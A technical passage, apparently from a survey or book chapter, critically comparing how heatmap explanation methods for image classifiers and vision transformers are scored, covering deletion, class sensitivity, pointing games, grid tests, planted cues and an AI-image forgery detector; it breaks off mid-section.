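Sparsity can also distort tests of faithfulness. In *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024) compared eight heatmap methods on ImageNet photographs. Sparse, pixel-level maps tended to do well on deletion and badly on insertion and average drop, and coarse maps did the opposite. To test whether sparsity was the cause, they blurred the maps from two sparse methods and rescored them with the same ResNet-50.

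| Score | Integrated Gradients | Blurred | SmoothGrad | Blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop (lower is better) | 96.85% | 44.99% | 96.99% | 49.11% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.387 | 0.565 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.059 | 0.134 | 0.101 | 0.109 |
| ROAD (lower is better) | 0.292 | 0.213 | 0.447 | 0.185 |
| Highest pixel inside the object's box | 81.72% | 82.12% | 89.45% | 88.96% |

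Blurring adds no information about the network, yet it roughly halved the average drop and improved the insertion score. It made the deletion score worse, slightly for SmoothGrad and by more than a factor of two for Integrated Gradients. The share of maps whose highest pixel lies on the object hardly changed, so the blurred maps still peaked in roughly the same places.

ROAD is a version of deletion that fills each removed pixel with an estimate based on its neighbours. Blurring the maps improved ROAD but worsened ordinary deletion, even though both remove the highest-ranked pixels first. The difference in fill probably explains this. With a sparse map, the removed pixels are scattered and their neighbours are mostly intact, so ROAD can restore nearly everything. With a constant fill, the same pixels become specks of noise that may disrupt the network's prediction even where they cover nothing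 important. With a blurred map, whole patches are removed, which ROAD can't restore as easily.

A sparse method may therefore beat Grad-CAM on ordinary deletion because of those specks, and Grad-CAM may lead on average drop because of its coarse grid. Blurring the sparse maps to the same coarseness before the comparison, as Vandersmissen and Oramas did, is an easy way to find out how much of the difference remains.

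## Vision transformers: class sensitivity and concentration measured on the same maps

So far, scores for class contrast and concentration have mostly come from different studies of different networks. In April 2026, the developers of Decision-Aware Attention Propagation (DAP), a heatmap method for vision transformers, measured both on the same maps, along with deletion and insertion. They used 800 ImageNet photographs and four sizes of transformer: tiny (ViT-T), small (ViT-S), base (ViT-B) and large (ViT-L).

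On ViT-L, the method with the most concentrated maps had by far the worst deletion score, and the method with the least concentrated maps had the best.

### Two scores computed from patches

Each method made two maps of every photograph, one for the class the network predicted and one for the strongest other class. Class sensitivity compares how the two maps rank the patches, using Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

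The study prints the formula as $1 - \rho/2$, which can't be what its developers computed. Two identical maps would then score 0.5, but the study reports scores of 0.000. The formula that fits is

$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

Identical maps now score 0, and reversed maps score 1. With four patches, swapping the top two gives a correlation of 0.8 and a score of 0.1.

Two maps of pure noise would score 0.5 on average, higher than any gradient-based method scored on any of the four networks (the highest was 0.409). A high score therefore shows only that the ranking changed.

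The score also gives the dullest patches as much weight as the brightest. A transformer that divides the photograph into a 14 by 14 grid has 196 patches. If two maps have the same top 20 patches in the same order, and the other 176 are ranked at random, their expected correlation is 0.28, which gives a class sensitivity of 0.36. The overlap tests on convolutional networks compare only the top pixels, so they would have scored these two maps as identical.

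Concentration is the share of the map's total value that lies in the top 10% of patches:

$$\mathrm{share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{top } 10\%} e_i}{\sum_j e_j}$$

Here $e_i$ is the value of patch $i$. A flat map scores 0.10 and a map with a single bright patch scores 1. Unlike the Gini index, the share doesn't change when value moves between patches within the top tenth or within the rest.

Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better. Higher class sensitivity means the two maps differ more, and a higher share means the map is more concentrated, but neither score has a correct value to aim for. DAP's developers describe the share as a measure of concentration, not correctness.

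### Why attention rollout scores 0.000

Attention rollout gives the same map for every class, so the correlation is exactly 1 and the score is 0, whatever the photographs.

GMAR, a variant of rollout, also scored 0.000 on ViT-B and ViT-L, although it uses gradients. *GMAR* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2025) describes these gradients as class-specific, but the method only uses them to give each attention head one weight, based on the total size of its gradients, ignoring their signs. Changing the class can make some heads count for more, but it can't directly favour the dog's patches over the cat's. The printed procedure also always takes the gradient of the highest logit, so a program that follows it exactly returns the same map for every class.

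The low score of a third method is more surprising. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, set out to make rollout class-specific. They replace each attention matrix $A^{(b)}$ with the product of two matrices of the same size, its gradient for the target class and a relevance matrix $R^{(b)}$, which comes from a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP):

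$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \mathrm{mean}_{\text{heads}}\big(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\big)^+$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that the matrices are multiplied entry by entry, and the plus sign means that negative products are set to zero. As in rollout, the method then multiplies the results across layers. In the published examples of photographs with two objects, the maps for the two classes highlight different objects. But in the DAP study, the method's class sensitivity on ViT-B was only 0.027, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.95 between the two maps.

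One possible reason is that the relevance matrix adds little information about the class. Chefer and colleagues found that maps made with LRP alone are about the same for different classes. The choice of contrast class probably matters too, since the strongest other class is often a similar one, such as another breed of dog.

Some evidence suggests that the method responds to the class. Chefer and colleagues masked the highest-ranked pixels first and measured the network's average accuracy, so lower accuracy means a better map. Accuracy was 17.03% with maps for the predicted class and 16.04% with maps for the true class. The two maps are the same whenever the network is right, so the whole difference comes from photographs it got wrong. With partial LRP, an older transformer method, both figures were 19.64%.

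### Changing the map and changing it correctly

A small change in the ranking can still be correct. *FunnyBirds* (2023) tests this with computer-generated birds, each with a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. For each bird, the test picks two other classes that each share two parts with it, for example one with the same beak and wings and one with the same feet and tail. The map for the first class should give more value to the beak and wings than the map for the second class, and less to the feet and tail. The score is the share of these comparisons that are correct. Random maps would score about half.

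The test uses only images where removing the parts shows that the network relies on them in the expected way. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024) ran the test on their own method, LeGrad, with the same network.

| Method, on a ViT-B | Class sensitivity, DAP study | Correct direction, bird test |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.262 | 0.48 |
| LeGrad | 0.146 | 0.97 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.027 | 0.95 |

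The method whose maps changed most with the class did no better than chance at changing them in the right direction, while the method whose maps hardly changed was almost always right. A method can score close to 0 on class sensitivity and still score 1 on the bird test if its two maps are nearly the same but the "beak and wings" map is always slightly brighter on the beak and wings.

The comparison is limited because the birds are cartoons and the two networks were trained differently. Researchers also adapt Grad-CAM to transformers in several ways. Chefer and colleagues apply it to the last attention layer, while Bousselham and colleagues found that layer 8 worked best on their ViT-B. I would still trust the bird test more for judging whether a map explains the class, because noise can't score well on it.

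In *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023) use another test that noise can't pass. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs that contain objects of several classes and blurred the pixels in the order a map ranked them, once from most to least important and once in reverse. They measured faithfulness as the area between the two curves of the target class's logit. Then they repeated the test with the map for a different object in the photograph, still tracking the original target's logit. A class-specific method should do much worse with the wrong map.

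The loss was 739 for CDAM, the paper's own method, 681 for Grad-CAM, 293 for a later method by Chefer and colleagues, 3 for partial LRP and 0 for the attention map. Grad-CAM did well here, although it failed the bird test. A coarse map may be good enough for the easier task of telling a burger from a hot dog beside it, but not for telling which parts of one bird belong to which class.

### DAP's class signal comes from Grad-CAM

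DAP also starts from rollout. It computes a Grad-CAM map for the target class, which gives each patch $j$ a value $d_j$, and uses these values to adjust the attention in every layer. With $A_{ij}$ for the attention that patch $i$ pays to patch $j$, the adjusted attention is

$$\frac{A_{ij}\,d_i\,d_j}{\sum_k A_{ik}\,d_i\,d_k} = \frac{A_{ij}\,d_j}{\sum_k A_{ik}\,d_k}$$

The value $d_i$ cancels because it appears in every term of the row. Suppose 0.4 of a patch's attention goes to a dog patch and 0.6 to a cat patch. If the Grad-CAM map for "dog" is 0.8 on the dog patch and 0.2 on the cat patch, the adjusted attention is 0.73 to the dog and 0.27 to the cat. If the map for "cat" has these values reversed, the adjusted attention is 0.14 to the dog and 0.86 to the cat.

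The attention is the same for every class, so all of DAP's information about the class comes from the Grad-CAM values. The two methods therefore have almost the same class sensitivity: 0.259 for DAP and 0.262 for Grad-CAM on ViT-B, and 0.355 for both on ViT-L.

The developers also tested simpler ways of using the Grad-CAM values. "Probability kept" is the target's probability when only the top 10% of patches remain visible, divided by its probability on the whole photograph.

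| Version, on ViT-B | Class sensitivity | Probability kept | Share in top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Grad-CAM values | 0.000 | 0.273 | 0.229 |
| Grad-CAM values applied once, at the end | 0.252 | 0.629 | 0.276 |
| Grad-CAM values applied in every layer (DAP) | 0.259 | 0.633 | 0.358 |

Multiplying a finished rollout map by a Grad-CAM map gives nearly all the class sensitivity and retained probability. Applying the Grad-CAM values in every layer mainly makes the map more concentrated, as one would expect from repeatedly favouring the same patches. The pattern is the same on ViT-L.

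(A fourth version, which uses only $d_i$, scored 0.198 on class sensitivity. With the normalisation above, $d_i$ would cancel and the score would be 0.000, so the developers must have normalised that version differently.)

The main evidence for preferring DAP to the simpler product is a different score, the correlation between the map after each layer and the method's own final map. It was 0.865 for DAP and −0.134 for the version that applies the values at the end. This score is weak evidence of faithfulness, because favouring the same patches in every layer makes the layers' maps alike, and a method that returned one fixed map at every layer would score 1.

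### Concentrated maps with the wrong patches

The contrast between concentration and faithfulness is clearest for CDAM and LeGrad. CDAM works only in the last block of the transformer. It multiplies each component of a patch's internal representation $T_i$ by the gradient of the target logit $f_c$ and adds up the products:

$$S_{i,c} = \sum_j T_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial T_{ij}}$$

Positive values mark evidence for the class and negative values mark evidence against it. Brocki and colleagues caution that CDAM may not explain the whole network, because it stops at the last block.

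LeGrad computes a class score from each layer's output and takes the gradient of that score with respect to the layer's attention matrix. It then sets negative gradients to zero and averages over heads, patches and layers. The map is built from gradients alone, so a patch doesn't become bright just because it receives a lot of attention.

The table shows the DAP study's results on ViT-L, in order of deletion score. AGCAM is another method that combines attention with class gradients.

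| Method | Class sensitivity | Share in top 10% | Deletion | Insertion | Probability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeGrad | 0.132 | 0.180 | 0.343 | 0.805 | 0.773 |
| AGCAM | 0.126 | 0.192 | 0.379 | 0.794 | 0.703 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.355 | 0.258 | 0.383 | 0.795 | 0.717 |
| DAP | 0.355 | 0.344 | 0.398 | 0.798 | 0.733 |
| GMAR | 0.000 | 0.225 | 0.565 | 0.686 | 0.292 |
| CDAM | 0.214 | 0.855 | 0.728 | 0.659 | 0.327 |

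CDAM puts 85.5% of its value in the top tenth of patches, but keeping only those patches preserves just 33% of the target's probability. LeGrad puts only 18% of its value in its top tenth, not far above the 10% of a flat map, yet those patches preserve 77% of the probability. Both methods keep the same number of patches in this test, so CDAM preserves less of the probability because it picks worse patches.

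Excluding GMAR, the more concentrated a method's maps are, the worse its deletion score. But GMAR's maps are also quite spread out and its deletion score is poor, so this pattern doesn't show that spreading a map out makes it more faithful. Class sensitivity doesn't predict faithfulness either. LeGrad has the best deletion score despite low class sensitivity, and on ViT-B, CDAM has the highest class sensitivity of the gradient-based methods (0.303) and the worst deletion score (0.484).

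DAP's developers say it consistently beats existing methods. This is fair for the attention-based methods, but LeGrad and AGCAM have better deletion scores on all four networks. LeGrad's result is fairly convincing because it comes from researchers promoting a different method. Bousselham and colleagues had already found the same lead on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, although Grad-CAM did worse than rollout on a ViT-B in their test and better in the DAP study.

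### Is CDAM really that bad?

CDAM's scores on ViT-L are suspicious because its deletion score (0.728) is higher than its insertion score (0.659), while a random patch order would average the same on both. Inserting the top patches first produces the same images, in reverse order, as deleting the bottom patches first. With the same fill in both tests, a map's insertion score therefore equals the deletion score of the map with its patch ranking reversed. Reversing the rankings in CDAM's maps would then improve both scores.

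The treatment of negative values could be responsible. The concentration score requires non-negative values, so CDAM's negative ones must be removed or made positive. If the deletion test also used absolute values, it would remove strong evidence against the class early, which would raise the class's probability.

Another possible cause is the network. Bousselham and colleagues observed that raw attention in transformers tends to have a few very bright spots, often in the background. A map that multiplies the attention by something else can keep these spots. It would then be highly concentrated, but deleting those patches would change the prediction very little.

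CDAM did much better in tests by Brocki and colleagues, who used a small transformer with 8-by-8-pixel patches and blurred the removed pixels. Its faithfulness score was 632, against 643 for Grad-CAM, even though its maps were sparser, with 88% of pixels below 5% of the highest value, compared with 54% for Grad-CAM. They also report far better results when they took the gradients after a normalisation step inside the block, so a small difference in implementation may matter a lot. The DAP study is good evidence that a concentrated map can be unfaithful, but weaker evidence that CDAM's maps generally are.

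### Black patches or no patches

The probability-kept test blacks out the patches outside the top tenth and gives the network the altered photograph. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) reports that blacking out random patches of ImageNet photographs shifted a ResNet-50's predictions towards classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", because the network was classifying the pattern of black squares.

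A transformer doesn't need a complete image, so unwanted patches can be left out of its input. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends leaving them out for this reason. Jain and colleagues left patches out of the input to a ViT-S, which mostly kept its original prediction even with large parts of the photograph missing. Their main comparison changes both the network and the way of removing patches, so it doesn't show how much each contributes to the benefit.

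Another problem is that deletion removes patches cumulatively. The rest of the image is gone by the time the test reaches the lowest-ranked patches, so the test never compares the effect of removing the sky with that of removing the elephant. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* that the usual deletion scores do not reliably distinguish some advanced transformer methods from random maps.

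Their alternative, SaCo, divides the pixels into groups by rank and replaces one group at a time with the image's mean colour. For every pair of groups, it checks whether the one with more value in the map also causes the larger fall in probability. If so, it adds the difference in value to a total, and otherwise it subtracts it. Dividing the total by the sum of all the differences gives a score between −1 and 1.

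Suppose three groups have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of a map's value, and replacing each one lowers the probability by 0.20, 0.30 and 0.05 respectively. The first group has a larger share than the second but causes a smaller fall, so this pair subtracts the difference between their shares, 0.3. The other two pairs are in the right order and add 0.5 and 0.2. The net total is 0.4, which is divided by the sum of the three differences, 1.0, to give a score of 0.4. If a more concentrated map had shares of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02 for the same groups, the first pair would subtract 0.82 and the other two would add 0.94 in total, for a score of 0.12 / 1.76, or about 0.07. Deletion would score both maps the same, because they rank the groups in the same order.

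SaCo would therefore be a good test for CDAM, since it penalises a map for putting most of its value on the wrong patches. Repeating the DAP comparison with patches left out instead of blacked out would also help. The gap between LeGrad and CDAM is probably large enough to remain, but the order of the four best methods on ViT-L might change. Their deletion scores lie between 0.343 and 0.398, and a change of fill has reordered methods that were further apart.

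## Images where the right location is known: boxes, masks, grids and planted marks

Deletion scores depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. Other tests delete nothing and compare the heatmap with a location known in advance, such as an outlined object, a tile in a collage, or a mark planted by the experimenter. These tests measure faithfulness only if the network uses that location, and for most photographs this is unknown.

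### Does the brightest pixel land on the object?

Zhang and colleagues, who developed excitation backpropagation (EB), also devised the simplest of these tests, the pointing game. For a photograph that contains a dog, one computes the map for "dog" and finds the pixel with the highest value. If that pixel is on a dog, the map scores a hit. The score is the share of hits in each category, averaged over the categories. Only the peak counts, so a map can score a hit even if most of its value is outside the dog.

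The table shows results for GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, on PASCAL VOC and on COCO, a dataset of more crowded everyday scenes with 80 object categories. In the difficult images, the target objects cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present.

| Method | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.5% | 42.6% | 27.7% | 19.4% |
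| LRP | 72.8% | 50.2% | 40.2% | 32.7% |
| Gradient | 79.3% | 61.4% | 42.6% | 36.3% |
| CAM | 80.8% | 61.9% | 41.6% | 35.0% |
| EB | 79.3% | 60.4% | 43.6% | 37.1% |
| c-EB (contrastive) | 85.1% | 72.3% | 53.8% | 48.3% |

Always pointing at the centre of the image, which requires no network, scores 69.5% on VOC because photographers tend to put their subject there. LRP scored slightly lower, at 68.1%, on CNN-S, a variant of the older AlexNet. Zhang and colleagues call the pointing game trivial for images with large dominant objects.

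Ties for the highest pixel can also inflate scores. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), the Quantus toolkit counts a hit if any of the tied pixels is on the object. LIME gives every pixel in a region the same value, so hundreds or thousands of pixels can share the maximum. Picking one of the tied pixels at random removed most of the advantage of LIME and a similar method, KernelSHAP. Taken literally, the rule also gives a hit to a blank map, because all its pixels tie for the maximum.

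### Counting the whole map

The energy-based pointing game, from *Score-CAM* (2019), uses every pixel. With $e_i$ for the value of pixel $i$ and $B$ for the pixels inside the object's box, the score is

$$\text{energy} = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} e_i}{\sum_{i} e_i}$$

The test used 500 ImageNet photographs with one box each, leaving out those where the object filled more than half the picture. ScoreCAM, the paper's own method, put 63.7% of its value inside the box, compared with 48.1% for Grad-CAM and 36.3% for RISE. A flat map would score the average share of the image that the boxes cover. The paper doesn't give that share, so it is unclear whether RISE did better than a flat map.

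The energy score also depends on how one scales the map. Suppose an image has four equal regions with map values of 5, 3, 3 and 3, and the object fills the first. The score is 5/14, or 36%. Squaring the values raises it to 48%, and subtracting the lowest value from each raises it to 100%. Neither change moves the peak or adds information about the network. RISE's maps tend to have substantial values everywhere, which probably explains part of its low score.

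*Score-CAM* notes that outlines would be more accurate than boxes, since a box also contains background.

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) compared 13 heatmap methods on eight networks, explaining the class that each network predicted. It used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a part of ImageNet with pixel-precise outlines. The pointing game used the smallest box containing the outline, while the energy version used the outline itself.

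The boxes cover 59% of the image on average, so a random point lands in the box about 59% of the time. The outlines cover 18%, so a flat map has an energy score of about 0.18. The table compares Grad-CAM with VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies over noisy copies of the photograph.

| Network | Grad-CAM, peak in box | Grad-CAM, value in outline | VarGrad, value in outline |
|---|---|---|---|
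| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Random point or flat map | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

On Swin-B, a transformer that computes attention within small windows, Grad-CAM has a perfect box score, but its energy score, the share of the map's value that falls on the object, is only 0.51. Both can be true because the energy score counts the whole map and uses a tighter target than the box. A score of 0.51 is still 2.8 times that of a flat map, and a map computed on a 7 by 7 grid can't trace an object's outline. Even if an object filled exactly 3 by 3 cells and the map marked only those cells, smooth enlargement would spill about 16% of the value over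 the edges.

Nishankar and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM's apparent dominance is largely an artefact of scoring against boxes. When maps are scored against the object's outline instead, VarGrad matches or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. However, a variance is a squared quantity, and squaring a map usually raises its energy score, which may explain part of VarGrad's success. Squaring the Grad-CAM maps before scoring them would show how large this effect is.

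Grad-CAM does poorly on both scores for the two EfficientViT networks, which use linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation. On the larger network, its peak lands in the box less often than a random point would. Nishankar and colleagues found that the last feature maps in EfficientViT networks are flatter than Swin-B's, and suggest that Grad-CAM then forms a sharp peak in the wrong place. Grad-CAM's heatmaps are also more concentrated on EfficientViT-B2 (Gini index 0.75) than on Swin-B (0.46), where they are much better placed. Across the benchmark, LIME usually had the most concentrated heatmaps (0.76 to 0.90) and RISE the least (below 0.04), though the researchers caution that differences in resolution affect this comparison.

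The ranking of methods by box score only partly carried over from one network to another. Across all pairs of networks, the average correlation between rankings was 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.48. Identical rankings would give 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Some of the disagreement is probably noise. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven applicable methods scored between 0.92 and 0.98, so their order means little.

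When six methods are ranked by their published outline scores, the average correlation between the rankings on two networks is about 0.37, nearly the same as by box. The average is 0.79 among the six networks without linear attention, but −0.19 between those six and the two EfficientViTs, which use it. So the rankings of these methods carry over fairly well, except to networks with linear attention. Nishankar and colleagues did not search for the best Grad-CAM layer on each network, so a different layer might reduce the gap.

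We can't tell from the benchmark whether the methods with better location scores are also more faithful. One of its two faithfulness tests repeatedly alters 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image, and correlates their value in the map with the change in the output. The average correlations all lie between −0.07 and 0.09, and the test could not distinguish the methods.

### Location without contrast

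When each photograph has one labelled object, the test checks the map for only one class. A method that returned the same map for every class would not be penalised, and a program that finds the most prominent object without using the network could score very well.

The original pointing game was better in this respect because it tests every labelled category in a photograph. A map that ignores the class normally has only one peak, so if a photograph shows a dog and a cat side by side, the peak can be on only one of them. This may be why the subtraction in c-EB raised the score more on the difficult VOC images (11.9 points) than on all VOC images (5.8 points). The difficult images also have smaller objects, however, so contrast may not be the only reason.

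Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, proposed a version that requires contrast on every image, the grid pointing game. They tile photographs of different classes into one large image, compute a map for each class, and measure how much of the map's positive value falls in the right tile. With $V_j$ for the total positive value in tile $j$, and $t$ for the tile that shows the target class, the score is

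$$\text{grid score} = \frac{V_t}{\sum_j V_j}$$

In a two-by-two example, the tiles show a dog, a cat, an airliner and a teapot. The columns give the total positive value in each tile for three maps.

| Tile | Map for "dog" | Map for "cat" | Same map for every class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Cat | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Airliner | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Teapot | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The map for "dog" scores 6/10, or 60%, and the map for "cat" scores 50%. A uniform map scores 25% for every class. The map in the last column scores 40% for "dog", 30% for "cat", 20% for "airliner" and 10% for "teapot", which also averages 25%. Any map that ignores the class has this average, because its four scores add up to 100%. Noise averages 25% too, so unlike a simple distance between two maps, this score doesn't reward random differences. The test is coarse, though, because it counts the dog's nose and the wall behind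 the dog equally.

Böhle and colleagues used three-by-three grids of small photographs, on which a uniform map scores 11%. They chose photographs the network classified confidently, because a map can't be expected to pick out a tile the network wouldn't recognise on its own. They introduced the score to evaluate their own type of network, whose output breaks down exactly into contributions from the pixels. Those contributions scored higher than all the heatmap methods they tried on the same network.

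### Comparing methods at the same depth

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, used two-by-two grids of ImageNet photographs, each of which the network had classified with a probability of at least 0.99. Gradient-based maps did badly at the pixel level, with positive values almost as likely to fall outside the right tile as inside it. Grad-CAM did well, but it normally explains only the last step of the network, from the final feature maps to the logits. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did about as well when applied to the same feature maps.

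Blurring the pixel-level maps also helped. On VGG11, Integrated Gradients with a wide blur outperformed Grad-CAM, even though it explained the whole network. This may be because the score includes only positive values, and blurring lets negative values cancel nearby positive ones before the score is computed. For example, if the right tile has pixel values of 5, −3, 4 and −2, and a wrong tile has 4, −5, 3 and −4, the positive values sum to 9 and 7, so the score is 56%. Averaging within each tile first gives 1 and −0.5, which raises the score to 100%.

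However, the blur did not systematically improve gradient times input on ResNet18 or on a version of VGG11 with batch normalisation, a layer that recentres the network's internal values around zero. Rao and colleagues think the recentring scrambles which contributions are positive.

### Tiles that the network cannot use

In an ordinary grid, every tile can affect every logit. Rao and colleagues therefore built a variant called DiFull, in which each tile passes through the network separately and has its own classifier. Nothing in the other tiles can affect the target's output, so any nonzero attribution to them is certainly wrong. They also put the same class in the top left and bottom right tiles. A method that highlights everything that looks like the class, whether or not the network used it, will mark both.

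Grad-CAM marked both dogs. To see why, suppose each tile is a single cell and a feature map for muzzles is 1 on both dogs. Only the top left dog affects the output, so the gradient is 1 there and 0 in the other three cells. Grad-CAM averages the gradient to 0.25 and multiplies the whole feature map by it, which gives 0.25 on each dog and a score of 50%. LayerCAM instead multiplies each cell by its own gradient, which gives 1 on the top left dog, 0 on the other dog and a score of 100%.

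This error matters less for many ordinary networks. A standard ResNet averages its last feature maps over the whole image before classifying, so the gradient is the same in every cell of a given map, and Grad-CAM loses no information by averaging it.

The gradient methods scored almost perfectly on DiFull, but this was nearly guaranteed because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero by definition. RISE was less reliable because its random masks can show parts of several tiles at once, and it credits all the visible pixels when the score is high. DiPart, a milder variant that keeps separate classifiers but lets information leak across tile borders, gave similar results.

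An extended version, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), covers seven networks and adds LRP. The tested variant of LRP did well on ordinary grids at every depth, but its success depended on the propagation rules. LRP can also give different maps for two networks that compute the same function. One could construct an equivalent network in which LRP assigns value to the disconnected tiles.

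DiFull can prove that a map is wrong, but a map that passes may still be wrong. As Rao and colleagues acknowledge, DiFull doesn't test whether the map highlights the correct pixels within the target tile.

### When the object is the wrong answer

An outline records where an annotator saw the object, not what the network used. In one of Zhang and colleagues' failure cases, the map for a photograph of a sink highlighted the faucet. They call this focus false and attribute it to faucets often appearing with sinks. But if the network learned to recognise sinks by their faucets, the map was right and should not have counted as a miss in the pointing game.

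The ordinary grid has the same problem. In one of Rao and colleagues' examples, two tiles show different breeds of dog, and covering parts of the second dog changes the logit for the first dog's breed. Choosing only confidently classified photographs doesn't prevent this. If a tile has a logit of 12 for its own breed and 7 for the other, and all other classes are negligible, the probability of its own breed is 0.993, but the tile can still contain a lot of evidence for the other breed. Rao and colleagues concede that many apparent failures on the grid may show features that the network uses.

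One way to find out is to remove the highlighted pixels outside the outline. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, did this for networks that label every pixel of an image. They measure the average probability $s$ of the target class within the outlined region, replace the top fifth of the map's pixels with a mean value, and compute the relative fall:

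$$\text{drop} = \frac{s_{\text{before}} - s_{\text{after}}}{s_{\text{before}}}$$

They do this once for the top pixels inside the outline and once for those outside. For example, if removing highlighted rails beside a train lowered $s$ from 0.9 to 0.6, the drop outside the outline would be $(0.9 - 0.6)/0.9 \approx 0.33$.

That result would show that the network uses the rails, so a map that highlights them would be correct. Sakib and colleagues nevertheless treat a large drop outside the outline as undesirable and call it leakage. It may well be undesirable in a network, but it is not a fault in the map. Their measurement is useful for testing whether the surroundings matter, but their ranking penalises maps that correctly highlight them.

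### A white square in the corner

A more direct solution is to decide in advance what the network will use. In the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (September 2026), Birchfield trained two small networks to tell cats from automobiles, with 300 training photographs of each. For one network, a white square of 5 by 5 pixels covered the top left corner of every training photograph of an automobile. The table shows both networks' accuracy on test photographs.

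| Network | Without the square | With the square |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.5% | 83.5% |
| Trained with the square | 63.0% | 98.0% |

The second network clearly relied on the square. If half the unmarked set was cats and the network recognised all of them, it recognised only about a quarter of the automobiles.

Birchfield then counted how often a heatmap's peak fell inside the square's location. The square covers 25 of the image's 1,024 pixels, so a random point would land there 2.4% of the time.

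| Network | Test photographs | Gradient map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | with the square | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the square | with the square | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the square | without the square | 56% | 92% |

The first two rows are good evidence for both methods, because the maps highlighted the square when the network relied on it and not otherwise. The 0% for the ordinary network rules out that the methods highlight bright squares whether or not the network uses them.

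The last row is harder to interpret. Birchfield takes it as evidence that Grad-CAM is the more trustworthy detector when the cue isn't visible, because the network still relies on the corner. But it isn't clear what a correct map should show for a photograph without the square. Highlighting the empty corner could be correct if the network treats the missing square as evidence for "cat", or if it still responds to whatever is in the corner. Networks of this kind usually add a border of zeros around the image, and a filter that learned to detect a bright square next to that border might also respond to a patch of sky in the same place. In either case, changing the corner of an unmarked photograph should change the output noticeably more than changing other areas of the same size.

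Grad-CAM's result could also come from blank maps. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so if nothing in the photograph supports the class being explained, the map is blank. When all pixels tie for the highest value, common software returns the first one, in the top left corner, where the square was. If Birchfield's maps explain "automobile", the second network could produce many blank maps for unmarked photographs, and each would count as a success. The ordinary network's 0% doesn't exclude this, because it comes from photographs with the square. Gradient maps use absolute values and are almost never blank, which would fit their lower figure of 56%.

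The 92% therefore shows that the peak was usually in the corner, but it does not show that Grad-CAM found a cue that was absent from the photograph. The book includes its code, so readers could count the blank maps, or move the square to the bottom right and repeat the experiment.

Even a clean result would cover only an easy case, because the square is small, bright and always in the same place, so the heatmap's peak has one correct location. If a network relied on the overall colour of the scene or on a texture spread across it, no single pixel would be correct, and the test would have to assess the whole map.

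## A detector of AI-generated photographs: heatmaps compared with maps that ignore the model

An image with a planted square has one correct place for a heatmap to mark, but a photograph made entirely by an image generator has none, because every pixel is synthetic. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Explaining AI-Image Detection* with marketplace review photographs, which people can forge to get a refund. They built a detector of forgeries and asked whether a heatmap could serve as evidence when someone appeals its decision.

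### A near-perfect detector of file formats

The dataset contains 169,751 real review photographs and 16,776 synthetic ones from ten generators. The detector feeds the output of a large pretrained vision transformer and 44 hand-designed pixel statistics to a small network, which returns a single logit that is high for synthetic photographs. On products that never appeared in training, the best version scored 0.9999 for the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and guessing gets about 0.09.

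However, the real photographs were WebP files and the synthetic ones were JPEGs. When Kuturin and colleagues re-encoded the synthetic test images as WebP, the score fell to 0.7254. The detector had largely learned to tell the two formats apart. A heatmap would probably not have revealed this, because compression leaves traces all over a photograph.

Their first repair was to re-encode the synthetic training images as WebP too, but the retrained detector learned to recognise the re-encoding. It scored 0.9976 on re-encoded images, but on synthetic files in their original format its median probability of "synthetic" was 0.0004, and it caught only 24.7% of them. The second repair gave both classes the same final encoding, which raised the score on original files to 0.892. They selected this detector, although it still depends on the format. When they tried eight ways of encoding each file, 33.0%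 of images changed class under at least one.

### The rule for accepting a map

Kuturin and colleagues compare every heatmap with control maps, which don't use the detector at all. One consists of random noise, one is a blob in the centre, and one marks the edges in the photograph. They blur the patches of the photograph in the order a map ranks them and average the fall in the logit:

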